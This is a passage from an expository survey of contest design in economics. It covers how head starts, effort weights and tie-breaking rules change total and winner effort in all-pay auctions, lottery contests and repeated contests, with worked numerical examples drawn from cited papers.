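Any head start reduces total effort here, because there is no inequality to correct. It never makes the favoured contestant work harder, but it does make the unfavoured one work harder when its value is high. With a head start of about 0.159, which maximises the expected highest effort, an unfavoured contestant with a value of 1 raises its effort from 0.5 to 0.58. The unfavoured contestant works harder for the top 60% of its possible values.

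The head start raises the expected highest effort only from 0.25 to 0.253, just over 1%, and lowers total effort by about 6%. A designer who cares about both should use a head start only when at least 63% of the weight is on the highest effort and the rest is on the average. At that threshold, the best head start jumps from zero to a substantial size. A very small head start is worse than none unless the designer cares only about the highest effort.

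### When one contestant moves first

So far, the contestants have chosen their efforts at the same time, but in a technology race, a company can often see a rival's product before deciding how much to invest in its own. Segev and Sela (2014), in *Sequential all-pay auctions with head starts*, studied an all-pay auction in which the second mover sees the first mover's effort and wins by matching or exceeding it. The second mover either matches that effort exactly or does nothing. This puts the first mover at a disadvantage, so it makes little or no effort.

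A working paper with the same title, Segev and Sela (2011), gives an example in which both contestants' abilities range from 0 to 1 but are usually low. When the contestants move in sequence, total effort is 0.082, about half the 0.167 they would produce if they moved at the same time. The designer can raise total effort by giving the first mover's effort extra weight, which Segev and Sela call a multiplicative head start, though it amounts to a handicap on the second mover. If each unit of the first mover's effort counts as about 2.5 units, total effort doubles to 0.165, almost as much as when the contestants move at the same time.

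The 2014 version also considers a fixed bonus. In the same example, a small bonus for the first mover lowers total effort. The first mover usually cuts its effort by the full amount of the bonus, so the second mover still has the same score to match. A large bonus can raise total effort, but only to about 0.148, which happens when the bonus is 4/9. The first mover then makes no effort, and the second mover matches the bonus one time in three.

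## How does a handicap work when luck also decides?

In a lottery contest, handicapping the stronger contestant raises total effort more than giving the weaker one a head start. In the running example, where the contestants value the prize at 2 and 1, total effort rises from 0.667 to 0.75 when each unit of the weaker one's effort counts double. This gain is much smaller than the gain from the best head start in the all-pay auction.

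To see why doubling is best, suppose a contestant with a chance p of winning raises its effort by 1%. Its score also rises by 1%, whatever its weight, and its chance of winning rises by about p(1 − p) percentage points. The contestant stops adding effort when that extra chance is worth exactly what the extra effort costs, so in equilibrium:

effort = p(1 − p)v

The weights affect effort only by changing p. With two contestants, one's chance is p and the other's is 1 − p, so p(1 − p) is the same for both:

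total effort = p(1 − p)(v₁ + v₂)

Total effort is largest, at (v₁ + v₂)/4, when each contestant has an even chance of winning (p = ½). The two efforts are always in the same ratio as the values, so the scores are equal, and the chances even, when the weaker contestant's weight is v₁/v₂ times the stronger one's, which exactly offsets the difference in values.

In the example, the handicap makes both contestants work an eighth harder, raising the stronger one's effort to 0.5 and the weaker one's to 0.25. The stronger one's chance of winning drops from 67% to 50%, and its expected payoff falls from 0.889 to 0.5. The weaker one's expected payoff rises from 0.111 to 0.25.

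*Maximum efforts in contests with asymmetric valuations* (Nti, 2004) found that the best design discounts the effort of the contestant who values the prize more, so that this contestant competes vigorously. Franke (2012) studied such weights as a form of affirmative action in university admissions. The result does not require contestants to know what the prize is worth. *Selective Disclosure and Scoring Bias in Contests* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2023) let a designer decide whether to reveal information about a prize of uncertain value, and total effort was still highest when both contestants had the same information and the scoring rule offset the difference between them.

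The designer also doesn't need to set the weight precisely. A weight of 1.5 for the weaker contestant gives a total effort of 0.735, about four-fifths of the possible gain. A weight of 4 gives 0.667, the same as no favouritism, because the weaker contestant is now the one who wins two times in three. Favouring the weaker contestant reduces total effort only if the weight is above 4.

### Three or more contestants

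With more than two contestants, the best weights no longer equalise their chances. Suppose the running example has a third contestant that values the prize at 0.5. Without weights, it makes no effort, because the other two already make a total effort of 0.667, which is more than the prize is worth to it.

Fu and Wu (2020), in *On the optimal design of biased contests*, simplify the designer's problem by first choosing each contestant's chance of winning and then finding weights that produce those chances. Such weights exist for any set of chances that adds up to 1, so the designer only has to maximise the sum of p(1 − p)v across contestants, where p is a contestant's chance of winning and v is the prize's value to that contestant.

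If three contestants each have a one-third chance of winning, slightly raising one's chance increases its effort at a rate of (1 − 2p)v, which is 0.667 for the strongest and 0.167 for the weakest. Shifting some of the weakest contestant's chance to the strongest therefore raises total effort. The designer should keep shifting chances until (1 − 2p)v is the same for everyone who competes. With two contestants, this rate is zero for both when their chances are equal, so shifting chances further would not raise total effort.

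For n active contestants, the solution is:

p = ½(1 − c/v), with each weight proportional to 1/(v + c)

Here c is (n − 2) divided by the sum of 1/v over the active contestants. With two contestants, c is zero, which gives the earlier result. With values of 2, 1 and 0.5, c is 1/3.5, or about 0.286.

| Values 2, 1 and 0.5 | Weights | Chances of winning | Efforts | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
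| No favouritism | 1, 1, 1 | 67%, 33%, 0% | 0.444, 0.222, 0 | 0.667 |
| Equal chances | 1, 2, 4 | 33% each | 0.444, 0.222, 0.111 | 0.778 |
| Best weights | 1, 1.78, 2.91 | 43%, 36%, 21% | 0.490, 0.230, 0.084 | 0.804 |

The best weights bring the weakest contestant into the contest but leave the strongest with an edge. Franke, Kanzow and colleagues (2013) proved in *Effort maximization in asymmetric contest games with heterogeneous contestants* that this pattern is general. The designer favours weaker contestants but never excludes the strong ones, and equalises everyone's chances only if the contestants are identical.

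They also found that at least three contestants should always be active, however weak the third is. If two contestants each win half the time, reducing their chances very slightly barely changes their efforts, because p(1 − p) is flat at its peak. Almost all of the third contestant's effort therefore adds to the total. A fourth does not always help. In the example, it should compete only if it values the prize at more than 0.286.

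*Effort Maximization in Asymmetric N-Person Contest Games* (Franke, Kanzow and colleagues, 2009), an earlier version, gives an example in which seven contestants with unit costs of 1 to 7 could compete for a prize worth 1. Without weights, only the two with the lowest costs would compete, and total effort would be 0.333. The best weights bring in two more contestants and raise total effort to 0.421.

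Fu and Wu add that, with three or more contestants, no contestant should win half the time or more. A contestant makes the same effort with a 60% chance of winning as with a 40% chance, so the designer can cut its chance to 40% and give the other 20 percentage points to its rivals to motivate them.

The advice changes if the designer cares about the winner's effort instead of total effort. Fu and Wu show that only the two strongest contestants should compete, and that the stronger of them should win more often. If they value the prize at 2 and 1, the weaker contestant's effort should count about 1.46 times as much, which gives the stronger a 58% chance of winning. The winner's expected effort is then 0.385, compared with 0.375 if both had equal chances.

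### When luck matters more

In Tullock contests more generally, a contestant's score is its weight times its effort raised to the power r, and a lower r means luck matters more. Fu and Wu study values of r up to 1, where a contestant's effort is r × p(1 − p)v, with p its chance of winning and v the value it places on the prize. Since r scales every effort equally, the best division of the chances of winning is the same at every r, but the weights needed to produce it change with r.

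| Best weights for values 2, 1 and 0.5 | Strongest | Middle | Weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1 (lottery contest) | 1 | 1.78 | 2.91 |
| r = 0.5 | 1 | 1.22 | 1.21 |
| r = 0.2 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.71 |

At r = 0.2, the designer should favour the strongest contestant. Luck has so much influence that, without weights, the contestants' chances would be closer together than the 43%, 36% and 21% the designer wants. At r = 0.5, the middle contestant gets the largest weight.

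This reversal can happen only with three or more contestants. With two, the best weight for the weaker one is (v₁/v₂)ʳ, which approaches 1 as r falls but never goes below 1.

Fu and Wu link their finding to European football, where luck matters more than in basketball and financial rules favour clubs with high revenues. They also construct a contest with ten contestants in which the strongest should have the lowest chance of winning, 9.2% against 11.0% for the weakest. In that contest, a better chance of winning raises effort less for contestants who value the prize highly. Whether a designer should favour weaker or stronger contestants, and by how much, therefore depends on details that may be hard to measure.

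In *Optimally biased Tullock contests*, Deng, Fu and Wu (2021) extended the approach into an algorithm that exactly solves Tullock contests with many contestants and a wide range of aims.

### Why head starts do badly

A contestant in a lottery contest uses a head start in place of its own effort. In the running example, the weaker contestant aims for a score of 0.222. If the designer gives it a head start of 0.1, it cuts its effort to 0.122 and still scores 0.222. The stronger contestant faces the same rival score, so it keeps its effort at 0.444. Neither contestant's chance of winning changes, and total effort falls by the size of the head start. But in an all-pay auction, the best head start leaves the weaker contestant's effort unchanged.

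If the head start is larger than 0.222, the weaker contestant stops making an effort. The stronger one then competes only against a fixed bonus, h, and its best choice of effort is √(v₁h) − h. This effort is highest when h is v₁/4, where it also equals v₁/4. In the running example this is 0.5, which is below the 0.667 that the two contestants produce without favouritism.

A large head start can raise total effort if the contestants are unequal enough. With two contestants, total effort under the head start is v₁/4, which exceeds the usual total once v₁ is more than three times v₂. With more contestants, Franke and colleagues show that v₁ must be at least three times the second-highest value, and that four times is always enough. The strongest contestant then faces the combined bonuses of rivals who make no effort, and it works as hard as it would against one equally strong opponent.

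| Total effort in a two-person lottery contest | No favouritism | Best head start | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values 2 and 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 (no head start) | 0.75 |
| Values 4 and 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Values 8 and 1 | 0.889 | 2 | 2.25 |

Weights do better than head starts even when luck also decides, because the weaker contestant also makes an effort. Franke and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of contestants and any head starts. The designer can remove a contestant's head start and, where necessary, adjust the contestant's weight so that they earn the same score through effort. Scores and chances of winning stay the same, but total effort is higher. Fu and Wu extend the argument to a broader class of contests and to any aim for which more effort doesn't leave the designer worse off.

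### Favouring one of two equals

*Biased Contests for Symmetric Players* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2016; journal version 2017) shows that favouring one of two equal contestants can raise or lower total effort, depending on how the designer does it and how costs rise with effort. Under many common rules, a very small bias changes total effort only very slightly, up or down.

Giving two equal contestants different weights in a Tullock contest lowers their total effort, whatever the cost function. But adding a bonus to one contestant's score and subtracting the same amount from the other's can raise total effort, if each further unit of effort costs more than the last but by a shrinking amount. Suppose the prize is worth 1 and effort e costs ⅔e^1.5. Two equal contestants in a lottery contest make a total effort of 0.794. Moving 0.2 from one's score to the other's raises the total to 0.801, because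 the favoured contestant cuts its effort from 0.397 to 0.269 but its rival raises its own to 0.533. This is consistent with Fu and Wu's result on head starts, which covers bonuses but not deductions.

The gain in this example is under 1%. It can be much larger when the contestants only look equal to the designer. Suppose one values the prize at 9 and the other at 1, and both know which is which, but the designer does not. Without favouritism, total effort in a lottery contest is 0.9. Now the designer picks one at random and counts its effort nine times:

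- If the designer happens to pick the weaker contestant, the contest is even and total effort is 2.5.
- If the designer picks the stronger one, the contest is hopelessly lopsided and total effort is 0.12.

The average is 1.31, so favouring a contestant at random is better than treating both alike. When the contestants are less unequal, the bad outcome outweighs the good one. A small bias helps in this kind of lottery contest only if one contestant's value is more than about 3.7 times the other's. Drugov and Ryvkin reach a similar conclusion for Tullock contests with weights, where bias can help if one contestant tends to be strong when the other is weak.

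### Cancelling a head start that already exists

A contestant may already have an advantage that the designer did not choose. Knyazev and Moser (2024), in *Offsetting Distortion Effects of Head Starts on Incentives in Tullock Contests*, consider contestants who are identical except for their head starts. The simplest remedy is to subtract each contestant's head start from its score, so that the score depends only on effort. A weight cannot cancel a head start in this way, because it changes how much effort adds to the score but leaves the head start in place.

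Both remedies treat contestants differently according to who they are. In *Discrimination in Contests*, a survey of such rules, Mealem and Nitzan call weights of this kind "overt discrimination" and warn that they may face legal barriers. Knyazev and Moser cite the US Supreme Court's 2023 decision against affirmative action and ask whether a designer could restore equal efforts with one rule for everybody.

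With two contestants, the only candidate is an exponential rule, which converts each total score s to e^(ks) before calculating each contestant's share. The chance of winning then depends only on the difference between the two scores. An extra unit of effort changes the odds equally for both contestants, so they make the same effort in equilibrium, if an equilibrium exists. With a suitable k, the organiser can also set the prize so that this effort is efficient, meaning that the last unit benefits society just enough to justify making it.

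This solution works only in some cases. In Knyazev and Moser's numerical example, one contestant has a head start of 0.5. Both make an effort of 4.08, and the contestant with the head start still wins about 63% of the time. If the head start rises to 0.6, this equilibrium no longer holds. With three or more contestants, no common rule of this type can make their efforts equal for every head start.

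### Where the bonus enters

The result that contestants cut effort by one unit for each unit of head start depends on adding the head start inside the lottery formula. In *Microfounded Contest Design*, Kirkegaard (2020) objects that economists often add biases to this formula ad hoc. The unbiased formula can describe a contest in which effort leads to a noisy performance and the best performance wins, but the biased versions often lack this justification.

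Yu (2026), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, offers a different justification, based on a list of properties that a contest rule might satisfy. Earlier lists usually required that multiplying everyone's effort by the same factor leave their chances unchanged, which rules out head starts. For example, if three contestants each have a bonus of 1 and make efforts of 2, 1 and 0, the first wins half the time. If all efforts double, its chance rises to five in nine, because the bonuses now matter less.

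Yu applies the scaling requirement only to the influence of effort. For any two active contestants, Yu compares the proportions by which each one's effort reduces the other's chance of winning. The ratio of these proportions must stay the same when everyone's effort grows by the same factor. Together with two standard requirements, this leads to scores of the form b + axʳ, where x is effort, b is a head start and a is a weight. The derivation shows that the formula is coherent, but evidence is needed to tell whether a particular competition works this way.

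Fu and Wu describe a version of the lottery contest as a research race. Firms put in effort to generate ideas, each idea leads to a prototype of random quality, and the firm with the best prototype wins. A head start in this race is a stock of ideas that a firm gets without effort. A firm that receives ten such ideas will generate ten fewer of its own, provided it had planned to generate at least ten.

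A bonus added to the measured quality of the final product can work differently. In Drugov and Ryvkin's tournament model, where luck adds to or subtracts from each contestant's effort, two equal contestants choose the same effort even when one has this head start. If small differences in luck are more likely than large ones, both work less than they would without it. The favoured contestant does not cut back more than its rival, so its chance of winning goes up.

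## What is gained by combining head starts and handicaps?

In an all-pay auction, a designer who combines head starts with weights can raise total effort to the full value of the prize, but in a lottery contest, adding head starts to the best weights does not increase total effort. Franke and colleagues proved both results and ranked all six pairings of contest and tools by the total effort they can produce. The table gives the ranking for the running example, where the contestants value the prize at 2 and 1.

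| Best design for values 2 and 1 | Total effort | Stronger one's chance of winning | Payoffs left to the contestants |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-pay auction, both tools | 2 | 100% | 0 |
| All-pay auction, head start alone | 1.75 | 75% | 0 |
| All-pay auction, weights alone | 1.5 | 50% | 0 |
| Lottery contest, both tools | 0.75 | 50% | 0.75 |
| Lottery contest, weights alone | 0.75 | 50% | 0.75 |
| Lottery contest, head starts alone (none is best) | 0.667 | 67% | 1 |

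With the best weights, the all-pay auction produces more total effort than the lottery contest for any number of contestants, provided the strongest values the prize more than the second strongest does. Without favouritism, the lottery contest produces more effort when the contestants are very unequal, as they are with values of 4 and 1. For those values, the best weights raise the total to 2.5 in the all-pay auction and 1.25 in the lottery contest.

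In the all-pay auction with weights alone, each unit of the weaker contestant's effort counts double. Both contestants can then reach a score of 2 before winning stops being worthwhile. The stronger one chooses an effort at random between 0 and 2, and the weaker one between 0 and 1, so their average efforts are 1 and 0.5.

Total effort equals the prize's expected value to the winner minus the contestants' payoffs, so the ranking follows from the last two columns. The contestants' payoffs are zero in all three all-pay designs, so those designs rank by how often the contestant who values the prize more wins it. In the lottery contest, the contestants keep at least half of the prize's expected value because the winner is decided partly by luck.

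### A take-it-or-leave-it offer

To get a total effort of 2, the designer gives the weaker contestant a head start of 2 and a weight of 0, and lets the stronger one win ties. The weaker contestant makes no effort, because its effort can't affect the outcome. The stronger one wins if, and only if, its effort is at least 2. In effect, the designer offers it the prize in exchange for effort equal to the prize's full value to it.

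A head start alone could not do this, because the weaker contestant could respond to an effort of 2 with a small effort of its own. Giving its effort zero weight makes that response useless. Kirkegaard had already noted that such an offer works with two contestants.

Franke and colleagues admit that a contest with one active contestant looks contrived, but they point to the pole vault, where the last athlete left jumps against the bar alone. The comparison suggests a simpler version, in which a designer who is free to keep the prize sets a minimum effort of 2 for everybody. Only the stronger contestant would be willing to meet it.

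### Choosing who wins

If a fair draw has to settle ties, the designer can still get as close to 2 as it likes by leaving the weaker contestant a small chance. The rules that Franke and colleagues use to prove this also connect the three all-pay designs:

| Weaker one's head start | Weaker one's weight | Total effort | Stronger one's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.75 | 75% |
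| 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.95 | 95% |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 100% (if it wins ties) |

In every row the head start and the weight add up to 2, so the weaker contestant reaches a score of 2 with an effort of 1, which is the most effort the prize is worth to it. Both contestants are left with a payoff of zero.

Total effort rises down the table as the contest becomes less close, even though levelling raises effort in an ordinary all-pay auction. Levelling works there because it removes the stronger contestant's surplus. Here the designer has already removed that surplus by other means, so further levelling only gives a better chance of winning to someone who will work less for the prize. Each percentage point of winning chance that the designer shifts to the weaker contestant reduces total effort by 0.01.

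Fu and Wu (2021), in *On the Optimal Design of All-Pay Auctions*, showed that a designer using both head starts and handicaps can divide the chances of winning in any way among any number of contestants and still take all the surplus. (As before, making one contestant certain to win requires a tie rule in its favour.) Each contestant's expected effort equals its chance of winning times the value it places on the prize. No contest can extract more, because a contestant can always make no effort and lose nothing.

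Their method first uses weights to give each contestant the chance of winning that the designer wants. Only the likeliest winner then has any surplus, and the designer removes it by giving all its rivals the same head start. Suppose the designer wants the weaker contestant in the running example to win four times in five. The designer counts each unit of that contestant's effort five times and gives the stronger one a head start of 3. The weaker contestant's expected effort is then 0.8 and the stronger one's is 0.4. The total of 1.2 is well short of 2 but above the 0.75 the two produce without favouritism.

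The designer then only has to choose each contestant's chance of winning. Fu and Wu consider a sports organiser who wants both effort and suspense, and so maximises total effort minus a penalty for uneven chances. The penalty is γ times the sum of the squared gaps between each contestant's chance and an equal share. If two contestants value winning at 2 and 1, the stronger one should win 62.5% of the time when γ is 2 and 75% when γ is 1. When γ is ½ or less, the added suspense doesn't make up for the lost effort, so the stronger contestant should always win.

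With three or more active contestants, there is generally no formula for the weights and head starts, so the designer has to search for them numerically. There may also be several equilibria, and Fu and Wu make the generous assumption that the contestants play the one the designer likes best.

### Who should win ties

The take-it-or-leave-it offer works because ties go to the stronger contestant, but in contests where luck matters, ties should go to the weaker one. In *Optimal tie-breaking rules*, Goel and Goyal (2023) studied two-person contests in which a tie becomes more likely as the efforts get closer. They found that both contestants work hardest if the weaker one wins every tie. The weaker one then gains more by closing the gap, and the stronger one has to get far enough ahead to avoid a tie.

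Suppose a contestant's chance of winning outright is its effort divided by the sum of its own effort and twice its rival's. Equal efforts then end in a tie one time in three. If the prize is worth 2 to the stronger contestant and 1 to the weaker, total effort is 0.75 when the weaker contestant wins ties, 0.615 when a coin toss settles them and 0.48 when the stronger one wins them. The 0.75 matches the best lottery contest because, when the weaker contestant wins all ties, the stronger one's chance is x₁/(x₁ + 2x₂), as if the weaker one's effort counted double.

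### What the designer has to know and promise

Combining the two produces the most effort, but it is also the most sensitive to the designer's mistakes. Suppose the designer believes that the stronger contestant values the prize at 2, when the true value is 1.9. The contestant then refuses the offer, and total effort is zero. With the same mistake, the head start alone would still produce total effort of 1.52, and the weights alone would produce 1.38.

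A designer who is only slightly unsure of the true value can protect itself, with little loss of effort, by asking for slightly less. If the true value is 2, asking for 1.9 gives up 0.1 of effort but gives the contestant a positive reason to accept. At exactly 2 the contestant has nothing to gain, and Fu and Wu point out a second equilibrium in which nobody makes any effort. A more uncertain designer loses more, because it must either ask for much less or expect the contestant to refuse often.

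The designer also has to measure effort accurately. Yu warns against treating head starts and weights as direct adjustments to effort, since designers usually see only a noisy signal of effort. If an effort of 2 had a one-in-ten chance of looking too small, the prize would be worth only 1.8 to a contestant who made that effort, so the contestant would refuse to make it.

The designer must also convince the stronger contestant that refusing the demand means losing the prize to a rival that did nothing. If the stronger contestant does refuse, the designer may be tempted to hold an ordinary all-pay auction instead. The stronger contestant expects a payoff of 1 from that auction, so if it thinks the designer will give in, it will accept no demand above 1, and half the effort is lost. A funding agency can bind itself by publishing its rules, but there may be no authority above rival states to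 make such a commitment.

### The cost of neutral rules

A designer may also have to treat all contestants alike, although some research funders favor certain applicants. In 2023, New Jersey's Clean Tech seed grant added 10 points to the scores of qualifying applicants that had never won a grant or voucher from the same state body. Fan, Kuang and Lu (2026) cite this bonus in *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* and calculate how much of the contestants' effort a designer loses by giving up such a bonus.

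In this model, two contestants compete in several battles at once, as two firms might compete across several technologies. The prize each receives depends on how many battles each wins. A neutral rule gives the same reward for the same number of wins, whichever contestant achieves it. The best neutral rule gives the whole prize to a contestant with a large enough lead and otherwise splits it equally. The best rule that can treat the contestants differently gives the weaker one a head start in wins, which may be zero.

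An extra win matters only when it changes the reward. Suppose there are seven battles and the stronger contestant has a 65% chance of winning each. For any given battle, the stronger contestant most often wins four of the other six, so effort is highest when it needs five wins to win the contest and the weaker one needs three. A neutral rule cannot set these different targets. The best neutral rule here is a simple majority, which produces 71.8% as much effort. If the stronger contestant's chance of winning each battle is 70%, the best neutral rule produces 59.2% as much effort as the best rule with different targets.

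Losses this large occur only between very unequal contestants. Luck matters so much in this model that, even at the highest decisiveness the analysis allows, the stronger contestant has a 65% chance of winning each battle only when the weaker one's costs are about 76 times as high. With an odd number of battles, neutrality does not reduce effort while the ratio of costs is below about 7.4, and it never reduces effort by more than half. However, Fan and colleagues' comparison covers only contests with very low decisiveness, so it does not show how much neutrality reduces effort in something close to an all-pay auction, where combining the tools helps most.

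### A favour that lowers the favoured contestant's chances

Head starts and weights are both linear, meaning each extra unit of effort adds the same amount to a contestant's score. A designer could use a nonlinear rule, but *A Possible Perverse Effect of Favoritism in Asymmetric Competitions* (Lu, 2021) shows that such a rule can hurt the contestant it appears to help.

In Lu's example, two contestants compete in an all-pay auction, each knowing only their own value for the prize. The weaker contestant's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The stronger one's value has the same range but is more likely to be high. Without favouritism, the weaker contestant wins about 43% of the time. Giving the prize to whoever has the higher virtual value raises total effort from about 0.41 to 0.45.

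Under this rule, the weaker contestant wins whenever the two make the same effort, but its chance of winning falls to 40.7% because the stronger one works so much harder. Lu notes that a linear favour always raises the weaker contestant's chance when values are private. This does not hold when the values are known. A head start of 1.8 with a weight of 0.2 also lets the weaker contestant win at equal efforts, but it cuts its chance from 25% to 5%.

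### Telling only one contestant what the prize is worth

A designer may also know something about the prize that the contestants do not. Total effort is highest when the contestants have equal information, but Deng and colleagues found that a designer who cares about the winner's effort may do better by informing one contestant and favouring the other in the scoring.

Suppose two equal contestants compete in an all-pay auction for a prize that is equally likely to be worth 10 or 1. If neither knows which, both treat it as worth 5.5. On average, total effort is 5.5 and the winner's effort is 3.67. Now suppose the designer tells only the first contestant the true value and counts the second one's effort double. The first contestant gives up if the prize is worth 1, but exerts up to 10 units of effort if it is worth 10. Average total effort falls to 5, while the winner's average effort rises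 to 3.75.

Neither change would help without the other. If the designer only shared the information, the first contestant would never need to go above 5.5, because its uninformed rival would not go higher. Changing only the weights would let the favoured contestant try less hard.

When the contestants are unequal, a designer who uses this method to raise the winner's effort should inform the weaker contestant and score it less generously than full levelling would require. If the designer can use the best entry even when it loses, the stronger contestant should instead get the information and a heavier handicap. Deng and colleagues mention Netflix, which ran a contest for a better recommendation algorithm and did not adopt the prize winner's entry.

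## Over several rounds, should past winners or past losers be favoured?

When the same rivals meet more than once, favouring the early winner makes the early round more worth winning but the later round less close, and favouring the early loser does the opposite. If the contestants are equally able, favouring the winner often produces more total effort. Favouring the loser can produce more when abilities differ greatly or when early results decide how many rounds follow.

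### A two-round example

Suppose two equal contestants compete in two lottery contests, each for a prize worth 1. Before the first round, the designer announces how much the first-round winner's effort will count in the second. Let p be that winner's resulting chance of winning again.

Each contestant then makes an effort of p(1 − p) in round two, as in any lottery contest with weights. The early winner expects a payoff of p² from that round and the early loser expects (1 − p)², a difference of 2p − 1. Winning round one therefore brings the prize of 1 plus this difference, which comes to 2p. Two equal contestants who compete for 2p make a total effort of p, so:

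total effort over both rounds = p + 2p(1 − p)

| Weight on the early winner's effort in round two | Early winner's chance in round two | Effort in round one | Effort in round two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 25% | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 1 (no favouritism) | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1.22 | 55% | 0.55 | 0.495 | 1.045 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.75 | 0.375 | 1.125 |
| 9 | 90% | 0.9 | 0.18 | 1.08 |

Favouring the loser of the first round reduces effort in both rounds, because the second round was already even. Total effort is highest when the first-round winner's effort counts triple in the second round, which raises the total by an eighth.

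### Why some bias towards the winner helps

Meyer (1992), in *Biased Contests and Moral Hazard*, found the same pattern in a model of careers. Two identical, risk-averse employees compete twice, and their employer cannot see how hard they work. Each employee's output depends on effort and luck, and the higher output wins. In round two, the employer can give the first-round winner a head start by adding a bonus to that employee's output.

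As in other tournaments, a little extra effort changes the result only when the two contestants would otherwise have tied. A bonus makes ties rarer if small differences in luck are more likely than large ones. But the probability curve for these differences is flat at its peak, so a small bonus makes ties only slightly rarer and hardly reduces effort in round two.

The effect on round one is much larger. The bonus raises the early winner's chance in round two roughly in proportion to its size, so both employees have more to gain from winning round one. Meyer describes this as a first-order gain and a second-order loss. In the lottery example, raising p from 50% to 55% increases effort in round one by 0.05 and reduces effort in round two by only 0.005.

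The designer should limit the bias because each further increase causes a larger loss than the one before. In the example, each further percentage point for the early winner adds 0.01 to effort in round one. The loss in round two from each further point is zero when p is 50%, reaches 0.01 when p is 75%, and keeps rising, so the designer should stop at 75%.

The employees in Meyer's model are identical, so the winner of round one was only lucky. The employer still does best by favouring that winner in round two, which gives early luck a lasting effect on their careers. But the employer has to commit to this bias. Once round one is over, an employer who wants effort would rather drop it, since two equals work hardest in a level contest. If the employees expect that, the promise of a bias won't make them work harder in round one.

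An employer who wants to promote the more able worker has a different reason to favour the leader. In *Learning from Coarse Information* (Meyer, 1991), the employer learns about ability from who wins each round. In the last round, the employer does best to favour the leader, who is probably more able. In earlier rounds, it is sometimes better to favour the loser.

A designer may even want to favour one of two equal contestants before either has won anything. In the single all-pay auction that Seel and Wasser studied, such a head start raised the highest effort but lowered total effort. Denter and Sisak (2016), in *Head starts in dynamic tournaments?*, found that when contestants compete over several periods, a small head start can raise the highest individual effort without lowering the total.

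### When the contestants are unequal

Ridlon and Shin (2013), in *Favoring the Winner or Loser in Repeated Contests*, studied a manager who runs two lottery contests between two employees without knowing which is more able. The manager's only evidence is the result of the first contest, and the employees know that this result will affect how the manager treats them in the second. To maximise total effort, the manager should favour the first contest's winner if the employees' abilities are similar enough, and its loser if they are different enough.

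The two-round example shows the same switch when the prize in each round is worth more to one contestant than to the other:

| Prize values | Total effort, no favouritism | Early winner's effort counts double | Early loser's effort counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1.111 | 0.778 |
| 2 and 1 | 1.333 | 1.405 | 1.123 |
| 4 and 1 | 1.6 | 1.511 | 1.623 |
| 10 and 1 | 1.818 | 1.525 | 2.282 |

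When one contestant values the prize at 10 and the other at 1, the stronger contestant wins round one about nine times in ten. Favouring the loser in round two therefore usually means favouring the weaker contestant. This makes round two closer and raises effort there by far more than it lowers effort in round one. For some intermediate gaps between the values, neither policy raises total effort. With values of 3 and 1, for example, doubling the weight of either the winner or the loser lowers it.

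Pham (2023), in *Essays on cost and surplus sharing games and contest theory*, considers a manager who can give one contestant training that cuts their cost per unit of effort by a fixed percentage. If the stronger contestant's unit cost is at least 27% of the weaker one's, the early winner should always get the training. Below that, it should usually go to the early loser, unless the training makes very little difference. For example, suppose training cuts costs by 20%. With unit costs of 0.5 and 1, total effort is 1.46 if the winner gets the training and 1.36 if the loser does. With unit costs of 0.1 and 1, the totals are 1.86 and 1.99. Without training, total effort is lower in both cases, at 1.33 and 1.82 respectively, because contestants exert more effort when their unit costs fall.

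Helping losers also gives contestants a reason to lose. Pham points out that if the first-round prize is too small, neither contestant will make any effort in that round, because each hopes to lose and get the advantage.

### When an early win can end the contest

A best-of-three contest ends after two rounds if the same contestant wins both, and this changes the advice. *Biasing Dynamic Contests Between Ex-Ante Symmetric Players* (Barbieri and Serena, 2022) studies two equally matched contestants in a best-of-three series of lottery contests, with a single prize for the overall winner. It finds that the designer should leave rounds one and three unbiased and give triple weight to the round-one loser's effort in round two.

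The weight of 3 comes from what each contestant has at stake. If the prize is worth 1, a deciding third round would leave each contestant with an expected payoff of 0.25. In round two, the leader gets 1 by winning and 0.25 by losing, so it has 0.75 at stake. The laggard gets 0.25 by winning and nothing by losing, so it has 0.25 at stake. Tripling the weight of the laggard's effort gives both an even chance of winning the round.

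| Best of three, prize worth 1 | Round one | Round two | Round three (expected) | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No favouritism | 0.328 | 0.188 | 0.125 | 0.641 |
| Early loser's effort counts three times in round two | 0.188 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.688 |

Meyer's argument still holds for the first two rounds, since giving the first-round winner a small advantage would raise effort in round one and barely lower it in round two. But it would also make a deciding round less likely, and Barbieri and Serena show that the effort lost as a result outweighs the gain.

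A designer often has to fix any advantages before play begins, as with home and away matches. Barbieri and Serena found that in this case it is better to favour one contestant in round one and the other in round two than to treat them alike throughout. The contestant favoured in round one probably wins it and is then at a disadvantage in round two, so the contest is more likely to go to a third round. If the two advantages must be equal and the third round unbiased, the best weight is about 4.25, which raises total effort from 0.641 to 0.655. The contestant favoured in round one wins overall about 48% of the time, so assigning the roles by coin toss would make the contest fair.

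### When each win brings a head start

In a series of all-pay auctions between equals, promising the winner of a round a head start in later rounds changes when the contestants exert effort but not their total effort. *Keep on Fighting* (Clark, Nilssen and Sand, 2014) analyses a series of T all-pay auctions, each with a prize worth v. After the first round, the contestant with more wins gets a head start of s for each win it is ahead. As long as s is small enough that the contestant behind always has something to fight for, total effort over the series is vT, whatever the value of s.

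If the winner of round one gets a head start s in round two, total effort is v + s in round one and v − s in round two. The head start is worth s to the winner, so both contestants compete for v + s in round one. If v is 1 and s is 0.2, effort is 1.2 and then 0.8. If the designer instead promised the head start to the loser of round one, total effort would be 0.8 in each round, because losing round one would be worth 0.2.

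The shift is larger in a longer series. With eight rounds, v = 1 and s = 0.05, total effort in round one is 2.4, compared with 1 if wins brought no head start.

After round one, the leader has more to gain from winning a round than the laggard does, because a win also protects its future advantage. This discourages the laggard at first, but the effect fades as fewer rounds remain. A leader that keeps winning also relies increasingly on its head start instead of effort. If the same contestant wins all eight rounds, its expected effort falls from 0.451 in round two to 0.211 in round eight, while the laggard's rises from 0.312 to 0.439. In the last round, a contestant who is behind always works harder than the leader.

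### Races for a single prize

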